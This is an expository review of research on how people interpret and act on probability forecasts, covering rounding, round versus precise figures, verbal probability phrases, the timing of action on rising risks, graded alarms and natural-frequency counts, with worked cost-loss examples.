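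To test the model, Tee and Taylor had 87 people gamble on roulette wheels that were partly gold. Each time, participants chose between a single wheel and a set of two or three, and won only if every wheel in their choice stopped on gold. The computer adjusted the single wheel until the participant chose it about as often as the set. For example, if the wheels in a set were 90% and 63% gold, someone who judged the odds perfectly would have no preference when the single wheel was 57% gold. Each person made between 600 and 1,000 choices. The researchers excluded people who repeatedly treated a set as more likely to win than one of its own wheels. The 16-category model was the best fit for 59 of the remaining 76.

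They also checked that their method could distinguish a 16-category scale from an almost continuous one. It found 16 categories in all 100 runs with a simulated person who used 16, and in none of the 100 runs with one who used the almost continuous scale. But the simulated people followed Prelec's formula exactly, and real people may not. If a person's true curve is smooth but has a slightly different shape, a stepped model can fit it better simply because the steps move each fitted point up or down by as much as three percentage points.

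The experiments also didn't test nearby probabilities directly. In the second experiment, the larger wheel of each pair took only five values, 16 points apart, so the flat stretches between steps come from the fitted curve. The model also treats the wheels inconsistently, distorting and rounding those in the set but assuming people see the single wheel exactly. A more direct test would show people every percentage from, say, 40% to 60% many times and check whether their choices stay level for several points and then jump.

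Even if the steps are real, they may come from judging coloured areas by eye, which readers don't have to do with a printed "22%". The result suggests that people may think of probabilities in coarse categories, but it doesn't establish that they ignore the difference between two written percentages.

People can make the same choice at a 1% risk and a 10% risk while knowing that 10% is worse, so the same choice doesn't show that the risks feel the same. Tee and Taylor predict that people would refuse to board an aircraft with a 1%, 5% or 10% risk of crashing because all three feel the same. But on their own illustrative curve, those risks have weights of 10.5%, 17.6% and 22.7%, which fall in three different categories. A simpler explanation is that all three risks are far above what anyone would accept in order to fly.

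Related evidence comes from people who produce probabilities. In *The effects of subject-defined categories on judgmental accuracy in confidence assessment tasks* (Browne, Curley and Benson, 1999), 60 people sorted their answers or forecasts into as many confidence categories as they liked, then gave each category a number. With more categories, people were generally better at separating likely from unlikely answers, but their numbers matched the actual frequencies less well. The two effects offset each other, so overall accuracy didn't change. This happens when fine distinctions carry real information but exaggerate it. The participants were also poor judges of how many categories they could tell apart, so asking forecasters how finely they can distinguish levels of confidence is unlikely to settle how many digits to keep.

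### When rounding could be nearly free

Suppose a reader's impression of a displayed probability is off by a random amount with standard deviation s, and this error is unrelated to the rounding error. The total mean squared error is then s² + w²/12, where w is the bin width. The average regret over evenly spread thresholds is L/2 times that sum.

With LeClerc's $6,000 penalty, a reader with noise of s = 10 percentage points loses an average of $30 a night even when the display is exact. Rounding to the nearest 10% adds $2.50 to that loss, the same amount as for a perfect reader, but this is small compared with the $30 lost to noise.

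Rounding would help if it made the reader's own error enough smaller, perhaps because round numbers are easier to compare with a threshold. A reader with an error of 10 points would be more accurate overall even if rounding to the nearest 10% only reduced that error to 9.5. For a careful reader with an error of 3 points, rounding would have to reduce it to below 1 point. A display with three equal levels is much harder to justify, since it would have to cut a 10-point error to less than 3.

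Showing any of this would take an experiment that randomly assigns people to see exact or rounded versions of the same forecasts and scores both groups against the exact probabilities. It would need many forecasts on each side of the threshold, and the threshold would have to vary so that people couldn't rely on one memorised rule. Repeating some forecasts would show whether rounding makes people more consistent, which is how it is supposed to help.

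Rounding could still raise costs even if a study found no significant difference. With the same design and the same variation between people, detecting a $2.50 difference in nightly cost would take about 380 times as many participants as detecting the $49 difference that Simianu and colleagues found. Experimenters could enlarge the effect by using only forecasts that rounding pushes across the threshold, but the result would then overstate the cost of rounding on ordinary nights.

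The closest existing experiment, in *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022), tested comprehension rather than choices. It showed 1,047 people short news stories with either exact or round numbers. In one story, 28,752 of 41,282 applicants were successful in the exact version, and 30,000 of 40,000 in the round version. Participants then recalled the numbers and used them to estimate new ones, such as the acceptance rate. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the value based on the exact numbers, even for people who had seen only the round ones.

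People who saw round numbers recalled 68% of them correctly, compared with 49% for people who saw exact numbers. They also got 60% of the estimates right, compared with 27%, and worked slightly faster. Nguyen and colleagues had adjusted the numbers so that the rounded versions were always within the 10% margin allowed in scoring, so rounding alone could never make an answer wrong. But the round-number group also made fewer of the larger errors, and errors of 100% or more were half as common.

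People reading a forecast can usually see the number on the screen, and "20%" is no shorter than "22%". Rounding therefore probably helps much less with percentages than it did with five- and six-digit counts. It could help more with a display such as "2,133 in 100,000", or when a reader must remember several forecasts at once.

### What a round number signals

People often take round numbers as approximate. Winter, Woodin and Lorson, in *Rounding and magnitude*, give the example of saying that 200 people attended a meeting when 197 or 204 did, which most listeners would accept. They found that this tolerance grows with the size of the number. Readers may likewise take "20%" to mean "around 20%". A forecaster who says "12%", however, risks seeming to claim accuracy to the nearest percentage point, as *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* describes.

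Health websites often report risks more precisely than is warranted. One online calculator put a 55-year-old woman's ten-year risk of breast cancer at 2.1%, and another put it at 5.05399%. Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011) cite this case in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, which tested how decimals affect readers. They asked 3,422 American adults to imagine using a calculator for their lifetime risk of kidney cancer. Each participant answered questions about real risk factors but received a randomly chosen result close to 2%. About ten minutes after finishing with the estimate, participants were unexpectedly asked to recall it.

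| Decimals | Possible results | Found it highly believable | Felt size of risk (0 to 1) | Recalled exactly | Recalled within 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 52% | 0.21 | 93% | 96% |
| 1 | 1.9% or 2.1% | 45% | 0.24 | 83% | 94% |
| 2 | 1.87% or 2.13% | 45% | 0.23 | 70% | 95% |
| 3 | 1.867% or 2.133% | 42% | 0.26 | 43% | 94% |

The number of decimals had a large effect only on exact recall, and few people need to remember a risk to three decimal places. It accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in belief and in how large the risk felt. A longer questionnaire made the risk feel smaller, and this effect was about as large as the effect of decimals on felt risk.

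Participants also compared two estimates side by side. 80% found them equally believable, 11% found the one with fewer decimals more believable, and 9% found the one with more decimals more believable. But 20% thought the number with more decimals was more scientific, and only 11% thought the opposite. So people can find a figure more scientific without finding it more believable. Witteman and colleagues recommend whole percentages, and their results give no reason to show decimals for risks of this size. They didn't test rounding 22% to 20% or ask anyone to make a decision.

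Wadhwa and Zhang, in *When Numbers Make You Feel*, did measure decisions, and drew a stronger conclusion, that health messages are more persuasive with round figures than with precise ones. In six experiments, people read messages with either round figures, such as 15.00%, or precise ones, such as 15.29%. When a vaccine cut the risk of bird flu by 60.00%, intentions to take it averaged 4.9 on a nine-point scale. When it cut the risk by 60.41%, they averaged 3.8, even though the second vaccine is slightly more effective. After a message about obesity, people who saw round figures reported eating 1.9 unhealthy items over the next day, compared with 2.7 for those who saw precise ones. In a laboratory in Singapore, students who read round figures about gum disease flossed for 58 seconds, compared with 47 seconds for those who read precise ones.

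Wadhwa and Zhang argue that the effect occurs because round numbers are easier to process, which strengthens the feelings a message arouses. In their last experiment, people who saw the round figure were more worried about catching the flu, and the difference in worry statistically accounted for the difference in intentions. In another experiment, the effect disappeared when participants had just recalled a time when following their feelings turned out badly.

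These effects are large for such a small change in the message, and several are statistically fragile. The flossing result was significant only when one unusually slow flosser was excluded. In the last experiment, the difference in intentions just missed statistical significance. The messages about obesity and drinking water had no reliable effect on what people intended to do that day, but what they reported doing differed a day later. Wadhwa and Zhang suggest that a direct instruction in those messages, such as "Eat Healthy!", may have weakened the effect on intentions, but that would not explain why reported behaviour still differed.

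The two sets of findings also conflict. Whole numbers made the kidney cancer risk feel slightly smaller, whereas round numbers made people more worried about the flu. The designs differ in the number of digits shown, which could matter. "2%" has fewer digits than "2.13%", but "15.00%" has as many as "15.29%" because Wadhwa and Zhang kept the digit count equal to isolate roundness. However, a display that rounds would show "15%", and a scientist would read "15.00%" as a claim of accuracy to a hundredth of a percentage point.

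A third line of research suggests that precise numbers have an advantage. Wadhwa and Zhang describe experiments by Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2013) in which participants saw answers to questions such as the length of the Amazon. Participants thought that people who gave precise answers were more confident, and were more willing to take their advice. Wadhwa and Zhang didn't find this effect with their own messages. They suggest that readers may treat precise figures as a sign of confidence when a particular person gives them, but not when the source is a news report or unnamed. If so, "22%" could signal more confidence when it comes from a named forecaster than from a weather app.

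Even if round numbers reliably increased protective behaviour, that would not show that they improve decisions. More flossing is probably good for almost everyone, but a road manager whose threshold for sending out trucks is 33% makes a worse decision if a round "20%" worries them enough to send the trucks.

### Why people prefer estimates that are precise and wrong

Even if people distrust needless decimals, they often prefer precise estimates to cautious, approximate ones. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995), people ranked estimates of uncertain quantities. In one question, they learned that the United Nations had 159 members in 1987 and chose the better of two estimates, "140–150" or "50–300". Only the second contains the right answer, but 90% preferred the first.

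Yaniv and Foster explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure inaccuracy relative to the precision that the estimate claims, as

(t − m)/g,

where t is the true value, m is the midpoint of the range and g is its width. The size of this ratio is 1.4 for "140–150" and 0.06 for "50–300", so the wide range is far more accurate by this measure. But a wider range is less informative, and in their model a reader's preference adds the two considerations together. Most readers accepted an error slightly larger than the stated width in return for a range they could use.

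This preference is reasonable. The midpoint of the narrow range is off by 14 and that of the wide range by 16, so someone who needs a single number does at least as well with the narrow one. The same measure also penalises false precision. The midpoints of "120–140" and "130–132" miss the truth by similar amounts, but the ratio of error to width is about 1.5 for the first range and 14 for the second.

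The trade-off may also affect how people state estimates. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), Yaniv and Foster asked students to estimate quantities such as the height of Mount Everest by giving ranges they were 95% sure contained the answer. Only 43% of the ranges contained it, and a typical student's ranges would have had to be 17 times as wide to reach 95%. The ranges were also no wider than those of students who instead gave a best guess and a "plus or minus" figure. Yaniv and Foster conclude that people use the width of a range to convey roughly how far off they expect to be, rather than to set limits that almost certainly contain the truth.

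They also point out that a forecaster gets credit for being informative immediately, while any penalty for being wrong comes later. A forecaster who wants to please an audience therefore has a reason to sound more precise than the evidence allows. The findings also imply that readers may dislike a broad band such as "10–40%" on a display, even when the evidence supports nothing narrower. However, these experiments measured which estimates people liked and didn't test how people would use them.

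### Numbers in place of words

Intelligence agencies have long had a different worry about precision, that numerical probabilities could bias both the analysts who write them and the officials who read them. Defenders of phrases such as "likely" make this argument, although rounding forecasts into the categories those phrases stand for makes the forecasts less accurate. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested these concerns in survey experiments with national security professionals.

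Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found that professionals who saw numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who saw words, and more open to gathering further information. This contradicts the fear that numbers make readers reckless. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers increased their overconfidence, particularly among those whose estimates were worst, which gives the critics some support. They think training may be able to correct this overconfidence.

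The two results concern different people, so they don't cancel out. An agency could keep giving numbers to its officials while training its analysts or correcting their estimates before passing them on. The first result also doesn't show that the officials made better decisions. Caution is right only when the risk isn't worth taking, and gathering information has a downside if the opportunity to act is passing.

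*Words or Numbers?* allows people's prices to be compared with a standard, the expected value of a lottery ticket. Each of the 200 participants named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket that might win 200 pence. The computer then made a random offer between 0 and 200 pence and bought the ticket if the offer was higher than that price. The best strategy was to name what the ticket was worth to them, because their price affected only whether the ticket sold, not how much they received for it. The study's probability phrases came from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports.

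| Chance of winning | Phrase | Expected value (pence) | Average price with figures | Average price with words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Exceptionally unlikely | 2 | 75 | 76 |
| 25% | Unlikely | 50 | 98 | 89 |
| 50% | About as likely as not | 100 | 120 | 109 |
| 75% | Likely | 150 | 154 | 140 |
| 99% | Virtually certain | 198 | 173 | 163 |

In these raw averages, the differences at 50% and above are only suggestive. They are clearer among people who translated the phrases roughly as the researchers intended, after adjusting for age, gender and some other characteristics. In that comparison, words lowered the price by 14 pence at 50% and by 23 pence at 75%, but did not reliably lower it at 99%. The researchers attribute this to ambiguity aversion, the tendency to avoid gambles whose exact odds are unknown. Someone may think that "likely" means 75% and still value the ticket less because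 they aren't sure.

With a 75% chance, figures brought the average price closer to the expected value than words did. With a 25% or 50% chance, people overpriced the tickets in both formats, so the lower prices they gave with words were closer to the expected value. The experiment therefore supports using figures mainly for high probabilities.

Figures made the security professionals more cautious but made the lottery players value a gamble more. One possible reason is that people who already favour an action can read a vague phrase as good odds, as Kennedy did with "a fair chance", while lottery players have no plan to defend and value a ticket less when its odds are vague. Neither experiment tested this. The lottery also offered only gains, and *Words or Numbers?* cites Kocher and colleagues (2018), whose work suggests that ambiguity aversion may be limited to gains with moderate or high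 probabilities. Flood and ice warnings describe losses, often unlikely ones, so replacing their words with figures may not have the same effect.

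## How does a coarse display change when people act on a changing risk?

A road manager may watch a forecast for hours before acting. On a coarse display, the figure stays the same while the risk moves within a bin, then jumps when the risk crosses into the next one. Rounding can therefore change when the manager acts as well as what they choose.

Suppose the chance of ice tonight is 25% at noon and rises by 2 percentage points an hour. The manager should act when it reaches 33%, at 4 p.m. A display that rounds to the nearest 10% switches to "30%" at noon and to "40%" at 5 p.m., when the risk reaches 35%. A manager who waits for "40%" acts an hour late, and one who acts when "30%" appears is four hours early.

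The delay is the distance from the threshold to the upper edge of the bin, divided by the speed of the rise. The number of hours too early is the distance from the threshold to the lower edge, divided by the same speed. The two always add up to the width of the bin divided by the speed, which here is 10/2, or five hours. A coarse display therefore distorts timing most when a risk rises slowly. This display would stay the same for 20 hours if the risk rose half a point an hour, but for only 30 minutes if it rose 20 points an hour.

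A manager who watches the display continuously can do better than one who glances at it once. When the display changes from "20%" to "30%", the risk is almost exactly 25%, and when it changes from "40%" to "30%", the risk is almost exactly 35%. If the manager also saw "20%" appear at 7 a.m., they could work out that the risk has been rising by 2 points an hour and expect it to cross 33% at 4 p.m.

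That expectation may be wrong. If the forecast is for one fixed event, such as ice before 6 a.m. tomorrow, and the forecaster uses all the evidence, nobody should be able to predict which way the forecast will move next. A forecaster who knows at noon that the forecast will be 33% at 4 p.m. should say 33% at noon. A predictable rise means either that the forecaster is slow to take in new evidence or that the event keeps changing, as with "ice in the next hour" on a cooling evening.

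### Flicker at the edge of a bin

Near the edge of a bin, small changes in the estimate can make the display switch back and forth. One remedy is a margin, like the one a thermostat uses to avoid turning the heating on and off every few seconds. With a margin, the display in this example still switches up to "40%" at 35%, but returns to "30%" only when the estimate falls below 32%.

| Hour | Exact risk | Above the 33% threshold? | Nearest 10% | Nearest 10%, with margin |
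|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | Yes | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | Yes | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 34% | Yes | 30% | 40% |
| 4 | 36% | Yes | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 32% | No | 30% | 40% |
| 6 | 31% | No | 30% | 30% |

A manager with the exact figures would change course once, after the fourth hour. With ordinary rounding, a manager who protects only at "40%" changes course four times, although the risk mostly moves by only 2 points at a time. The margin cuts this to two changes. The number of wrong hours stays at two, because the margin corrects the third hour but makes the fifth one wrong. If the risk fell steadily by 2 points an hour, the margin would delay the switch back by an hour and a half.

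Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on whether the action can be undone. A road manager who sends out salt trucks at the first "40%" can't take the salt back, so later flicker doesn't affect the decision. A harbour can close and reopen, but every reversal disrupts its work, so it has more to gain from a margin. Showing the exact figure also solves the problem, because a 2-point change then looks as small as it is, although the harbour would still need a rule for small movements around its own threshold.

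### Chance by a deadline and chance per hour

Acting an hour late makes a difference only if harm can occur in that hour or too little time is left for protection. Suppose the forecast is for ice before 6 a.m., nothing can freeze before midnight, and the trucks need two hours. A manager who acts at 5 p.m. instead of 4 p.m. loses nothing. Rounding matters only if it leads to the wrong choice at 10 p.m., the last safe time to start. The regret is then the same as for a forecast that never changed.

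The cost is different when the danger is present all along. Suppose the figure is the chance of a dangerous gust on a bridge in the next hour, and closing the bridge costs a fixed amount for every hour it stays closed. Each hour is then a separate decision, and the regret adds up for as long as the bridge is wrongly open or closed. If g is the gap between the threshold and the edge of the bin, and the risk rises by r an hour, the total regret is

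L × g² / (2r).

With the same numbers as before, closing the bridge at "40%" is one hour late, with a gap of 0.02 and a loss of 0.01 L. Closing it at "30%" is four hours early, with a gap of 0.08 and a loss of 0.16 L. The loss from closing early is 16 times as large because the error lasts more hours and the risk in those hours is further from the threshold.

A display needs to make clear which kind of chance it shows. If the chance of harm is h in every hour, the chance of at least one harmful event in n hours is

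1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

If the risk of harm is 5% an hour, the chance of harm within 12 hours is 46%. Someone who compares the hourly 5% with a 33% threshold meant for the whole period will never act, even though 46% is above it. If six hours pass without harm, the chance of harm by the deadline falls to 26%, and with one hour left it is 5%. A reader could then make the opposite mistake and take this fall as a sign that the danger is passing, when the hourly risk is still 5%.

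People find it hard to add up risks over time. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Probability or time*, describe an earlier study by Kunreuther and colleagues in which people offered to pay the same amount for a protective measure whether it would last one year or five. Wei and colleagues tested whether replacing the chance per month with the average time until the event would help. A 1% chance per month, for example, becomes an average of 100 months.

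In the first study, 122 people chose between pairs of imaginary monthly lotteries, one with a larger prize and the other with a better chance of winning. People saw either monthly chances or average times to win, which contained the same information but led to different choices. When the larger prize had less than about a 2% chance a month, people chose the safer lottery more often if they saw average times. Above about 3%, they chose the safer lottery more often if they saw monthly chances. A second study with 136 people found the same reversal when the two lotteries in each pair had equal expected values.

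The reversal probably comes from the size of the numbers. Chances of 0.1% and 0.5% a month look similar, but the corresponding times of 1,000 and 200 months look very different. Chances of 10% and 50% look far apart, while 10 and 2 months don't. When 136 people rated whether the odds or the prizes seemed to differ more, their ratings followed this pattern and statistically accounted for much of the effect on choices.

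The third study used more realistic choices, including a lottery for car licence plates like the one in Tianjin. Each month, entrants had a 0.47% chance of winning an ordinary plate or a 13.98% chance of winning a plate for a fuel-efficient car. On a six-point scale, preference for the likelier plate averaged 3.7 when people saw the monthly chances and 4.3 when they saw the average waits (17 years 9 months for the ordinary plate and 7 months for the fuel-efficient one).

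All these lotteries had constant odds and offered only gains, so the results don't show when people would act on a growing danger, but they do suggest a problem with showing it as an average time. The displayed time would fall most while the risk was still small. A rise from 1% to 2% an hour would cut it from 100 hours to 50, whereas a rise from 20% to 25% would cut it only from 5 hours to 4. A reader might also take "100 hours on average" to mean that harm is 100 hours away, when there is about a 40% chance of it in the first 50.

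### When it pays to wait

The threshold C/L applies to someone who has only one chance to act. If they can still act after the next forecast, waiting can be better even when the risk is above the threshold.

Suppose a manager can pay 1 to prevent a loss of 3 that has a 40% chance of occurring. Protecting now is better than never protecting, which has an expected loss of 1.2. But a forecast tonight is equally likely to put the risk at 10% or 70%, and no harm can occur before then. At 10%, the manager would do nothing and expect to lose 0.3. At 70%, the manager would pay 1 to protect. Waiting for the forecast therefore has an expected cost of 0.65, which is 0.35 less than protecting now.

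In general, if C′ is the cost of protection after the update and p′ is the updated probability, waiting has an expected cost of

E[min(C′, p′ × L)] + expected loss during the wait.

E means the average over the possible updates. The manager should wait when this is less than C. In the example, the advantage of waiting would disappear if late protection cost 1.7 instead of 1, or if the update came too late for the trucks to finish. In the second case, the manager should send the trucks at 40%.

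*A dynamic decision model applied to hurricane landfall* criticises the usual cost-loss treatment of hurricanes for ignoring the option to wait for a more accurate forecast. It models preparation as a series of linked decisions by someone who knows that forecasts will improve. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* applies similar reasoning to officials who must weigh risks to life against costly false alarms, and argues that they would decide better with an estimate of the value of waiting.

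How long people can wait for a better forecast depends on how long protection takes. A city that needs 60 hours to evacuate has to decide using a 60-hour forecast, however much better the 24-hour forecast will be. In *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, Regnier (2020) estimated that for tropical storms, each six-hour reduction in the time needed can lower the rate of false alarms by more than 10% for decision makers in some regions who need 48 to 72 hours.

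For someone who can wait, an extra digit may therefore matter less than knowing the last safe time to act and how far the next update could move the forecast. A display could show "40%, next update at 9 p.m., last safe start at 10 p.m." The extra digit matters more at 10 p.m., when the person can no longer safely wait for another update.

### Experiments in which the risk changes

No published experiment seems to have shown people the same changing probability at different resolutions and recorded when they acted. The closest are two evacuation games in which everyone saw a coarse display.

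In *Collective Decision Dynamics in Group Evacuation* (Nguyen, Han and colleagues, 2016), 50 people played 144 rounds in which an imaginary disaster approached their town. The probability of a strike changed every half second. The computer rounded it down to the nearest tenth and showed it to players as up to ten red circles. A round lasted up to 30 seconds, and the disaster could not hit or miss in the first 10 seconds. Players started each round with 10 points and lost all 10 if they were at home when the disaster hit, 6 if they were in the shelter when it hit, and 2 if they had left home and it missed. Their pay depended on their final score.

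If players had only one moment to choose, they should have left when the probability p was above one third, the point at which 10p exceeds 6p + 2(1 − p). The display could not show this threshold, because three circles stood for anything from 30% to just under 40%. When people decided for themselves and there was enough shelter for everyone, they left at an average displayed probability of 65%. The true average was higher, because the display rounded down.

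One third was too low a threshold for most of the round because players could wait for a clearer picture, so they didn't necessarily leave too late. *Collective Decision Dynamics in Group Evacuation* (Schlesinger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016), a companion paper on the same game, fitted a curve to the chance that a player still at home would leave in the next half second. That chance was about 0.6% with four circles showing, 6% with six and 26% with eight. The best-scoring curve of the same type was almost identical.

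In the 16 rounds where people decided alone and the shelter had room for everyone, they still averaged only 91 points, well below the 112 expected of a simulated player that learned from each round. Some left in the first ten seconds, when nothing could happen and waiting carried no penalty. People also left early more often after a round in which the risk had suddenly risen to certainty while people were still at home.

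Some players left after the risk had risen steadily for several steps, even though it was still fairly low. They may have expected the rise to continue. Or, because the display was coarse, they may have used the direction of the last change to judge where the risk was within its bin. We can't tell these explanations apart because everyone saw the same circles, but we could if half the players saw exact percentages in another version of the game.

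Coarse displays may also make people act at the same moment. If one person's threshold is 42% and another's is 48%, an exact display lets them leave at different times. With circles that round down, they may both wait for the fifth circle and leave together. In one round with 25 shelter places for 50 people, the risk rose from 40% to 60% just as a strike became possible, and so many people left at once that the shelter filled within about a second. The disaster then missed. The players also had reason to hurry because the danger period had started and they were competing for places, so this round is not good evidence about the display. In a real evacuation, simultaneous departures could block the roads.

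An earlier version of the game shows more clearly that people respond to the timing of a possible strike as well as its displayed probability. *Measuring and Modeling Behavioral Decision Dynamics in Collective Evacuation* (Carlson, Alderson and colleagues, 2013) reports 47 one-minute rounds with 50 students and the same kind of circles. In some rounds the disaster could strike at any time after 30 seconds, and in others only at exactly 60 seconds. At high displayed probabilities, the fitted chance of leaving in any one second was 7% before the 30-second mark and 37% after it, so players treated the same seven circles as more urgent when a strike could come at any moment.

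Players were less good at waiting when waiting was safe. In six rounds, the strike could come only at 60 seconds and the shelter had room for everyone, so the best plan was to decide at the last moment. In three of these rounds, many players left well before the end, often after about 30 seconds. In the other three, the displayed risk never went above 50%, so few players were tempted to leave. When Carlson and colleagues repeated some of the risk patterns later in the session, players waited longer. They had learned about the timing, but their response to high probabilities had not clearly changed.

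In another game, people gave up a lot for a higher probability of success, which may be one reason for poor timing. *Outcome Probability versus Magnitude* (Young, Webb and colleagues, 2014) used a video game in which a crossbow recharged for ten seconds after each shot. In the first experiment, the chance that the next shot would work rose from 0% to 100% while its damage fell from 100 points to zero. In the second, the chance fell and the damage rose. Two continuously moving bars showed the current chance and damage.

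The expected damage of a shot (its chance of success multiplied by its damage) was the same in both experiments at every moment, so a player interested only in total damage should have waited equally long in both. When the bars moved at a steady rate, firing every quarter of a second did nearly twice as much damage over time as firing every five seconds. Yet after the first level, players in the first experiment had a 54–59% chance of waiting more than five seconds, compared with 5–7% in the second, where waiting lowered the chance of success.

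If people treat warnings in the same way, they may wait until they are nearly certain of the danger and leave too little time to protect themselves. But the players were seeking gains, and they lost only a few seconds when a shot failed. The game also had no version with a coarse display, so it doesn't show whether warning levels would weaken or strengthen the tendency to wait.

Avcı (2021), in *Impact of Risk Visualization Formats on Decision Making*, compared displays of a rising risk. The 228 participants considered imaginary balloons that earned a point with each pump but grew more likely to burst. About half saw the chance of bursting at each pump in a table, and the rest saw it in a line graph. They then rated the risk of one more pump and said whether they would take it. The format had no detectable effect on either answer. For example, when the chance of bursting was 25%, 43% of those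 with the graph said they would pump again, as did 41% of those with the table.

This result provides little evidence about coarse displays, because the table and the graph both gave exact chances and marked the current one in red. Participants also judged separate snapshots, with the balloon already partly inflated, so they never chose when to stop. With about 115 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points on any one question.

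| Study | Did the risk change as people waited? | Did it record time of action? | Did it compare displays? | Did it vary resolution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues; Schlesinger and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Carlson and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Young and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Avcı | No, separate snapshots | No | Yes | No |
| Wei and colleagues | No, constant odds | No | Yes | No |

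The evacuation games are the best guide to timing because they involved losses, real payment and a changing probability. They are good evidence that people consider the time available as well as the probability, and that some act too early. The two comparisons of formats are weaker evidence about timing. None of the five rows supports the claim that coarse displays make people act earlier or later, so for now that claim is based only on the arithmetic.

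### Warning levels and alarms

A single alarm is the coarsest useful display, because it has only two values, on and off. It alerts everyone at the same probability, however much time they need. If an alarm for icy roads goes off at 33%, a crew that needs six hours to get its trucks out gets no more notice than one that needs an hour.

Lowering the alarm's threshold gives more notice but causes more false alarms. Suppose the forecasts are well calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1. An alarm that sounds at risks of 33% or more is false about a third of the time. Lowering the threshold to 20% raises the share of false alarms to 40%, and the added alarms, for risks between 20% and 33%, are false almost three quarters of the time. All these shares would be higher for real hazards, where most forecasts are low. Because weak and strong warnings trigger the same alarm, people can't tell them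 apart and may start to doubt all of them.

A graded alarm separates the two, for example by showing amber from 20% and red from 33%. Sorkin and colleagues studied such alarms in 1988, calling them "likelihood alarms". In principle, a reader can ignore amber if protection is expensive and act on it if the potential loss is large.

Grading can also improve timing if people can prepare in stages. In the example at the start of this section, amber would appear at 9:30 a.m. and red at 4 p.m. Suppose a crew needs six hours to prepare, but only two if it is already on standby. With a single alarm at 33%, it finishes at 10 p.m. With a graded alarm, it can go on standby at amber and finish by 6 p.m. Standby also lets the manager wait for a better forecast before making the expensive decision, which is the benefit Regnier found in shorter preparation times. Grading helps only if there is something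 cheap and useful to do at amber. Otherwise, people are left wondering whether amber means they should act.

A tornado warning without a probability also gives every household the same alarm. Someone with a cellar can reach safety in a minute, while someone in a mobile home may have to drive to a shelter and needs to leave sooner. Adding a probability would let each household apply its own threshold, but people would have to interpret the number within minutes, and a 10% chance can seem reassuringly small. If being hit without shelter would be 100 times as bad as having to take shelter, the threshold is 1%, and 10% is far above it. A probability would therefore probably be more useful with an instruction for each type of home.

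Maps can also have hard edges. Hurricane forecasters often draw a cone around a storm's likely path, and readers may treat its outline as the border between danger and safety. Witt, Clegg and colleagues compared cones with animations of many possible paths, called dynamic ensembles, by asking people whether to evacuate towns at different distances from the central path. The animations made people more willing to consider evacuating towns far from the most likely path but still at risk. This fits the idea that an edge can lead people to overlook risks just beyond it. However, the animations differed from the cones in other ways too, and people were asked where to evacuate, not when.

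A study of medical test results compared levels with a continuous scale more directly. In *Effect of Harm Anchors in Visual Displays of Test Results*, Zikmund-Fisher, Scherer and colleagues (2018) asked 1,618 American adults to imagine finding their own results online. Each result appeared as a point on a line that also marked the standard range. One group saw a plain line. A second saw the line divided into coloured blocks with labels such as "borderline high", and a third saw the line change colour gradually. The fourth saw the plain line with an extra mark labelled "Many doctors are not concerned until here".

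The table shows reactions to results that were slightly outside the standard range and did not need urgent attention. "Urgent care" means contacting a doctor urgently or going to a hospital.

| Display | Felt urgency of liver result (1 to 6) | Would seek urgent care: liver | Would seek urgent care: kidney | Would seek urgent care: platelets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain line | 4.00 | 56% | 57% | 50% |
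| Labelled blocks | 3.96 | 58% | 54% | 53% |
| Colour gradient | 3.56 | 48% | 52% | 52% |
| Marked harm point | 3.08 | 35% | 35% | 44% |

The extra mark greatly reduced unnecessary urgency for the liver and kidney results. For the platelet result, the differences in intended care were not statistically significant. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues suggest the mark may have been less informative there because dangerous platelet counts lie close to the standard range. Results far enough outside the range to be dangerous alarmed all four groups about equally, so the mark did not make people complacent about them.

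Labelled blocks did little better than a plain line. This wasn't a fair test of low resolution, because people could still see exactly where their result fell within a block. The displays also showed laboratory values, not probabilities, and participants reported what they would do in an imaginary situation. The label on the harm point was itself medical advice, so part of its effect may have come from the wording.

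The study still suggests an alternative to warning levels: showing the exact value and marking the point where action becomes worthwhile. At 3 p.m. in the road example, the risk is 31%. A rounded display would read "30%", as it had since noon, and a single alarm would still be off. A line with a mark at 33% would show the manager that the risk was only 2 percentage points below the threshold. However, the designer has to know where to put the mark, and it would be wrong for anyone with a different threshold.

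## Do counts such as "15 in 100" lead to better choices than percentages?

"15%", "15 in 100" and an icon array with 15 of its 100 symbols coloured in all show the same probability at the same resolution, so rounding can't explain any difference in the choices people make with them. If one of them leads to better decisions, it must be because people read it more accurately, feel differently about it or give it more attention.

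Counts make clear which group a probability refers to. The patients who misunderstood the antidepressant's "30–50% chance" of a sexual problem would probably have understood "30 to 50 of every 100 patients". An icon array also shows the part and the whole together, so a reader can see at a glance that 15 is a small share of 100.

### Combining probabilities

The strongest case for counts comes from problems in which people have to combine several probabilities, as doctors do with test results. Suppose 1% of people have a disease. A test detects it in 90% of those who have it, but also comes back positive for 10% of those who don't. To find the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease, a doctor working with percentages has to calculate

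(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.083.

With counts, the doctor can picture 1,000 people. Ten have the disease, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 who don't have it, 99 also test positive. So 9 of the 108 people who test positive have the disease, or about 8%. Counts make this easier because the 9 and the 99 come from the same 1,000 people and already reflect how rare the disease is, so the doctor only has to add and divide.

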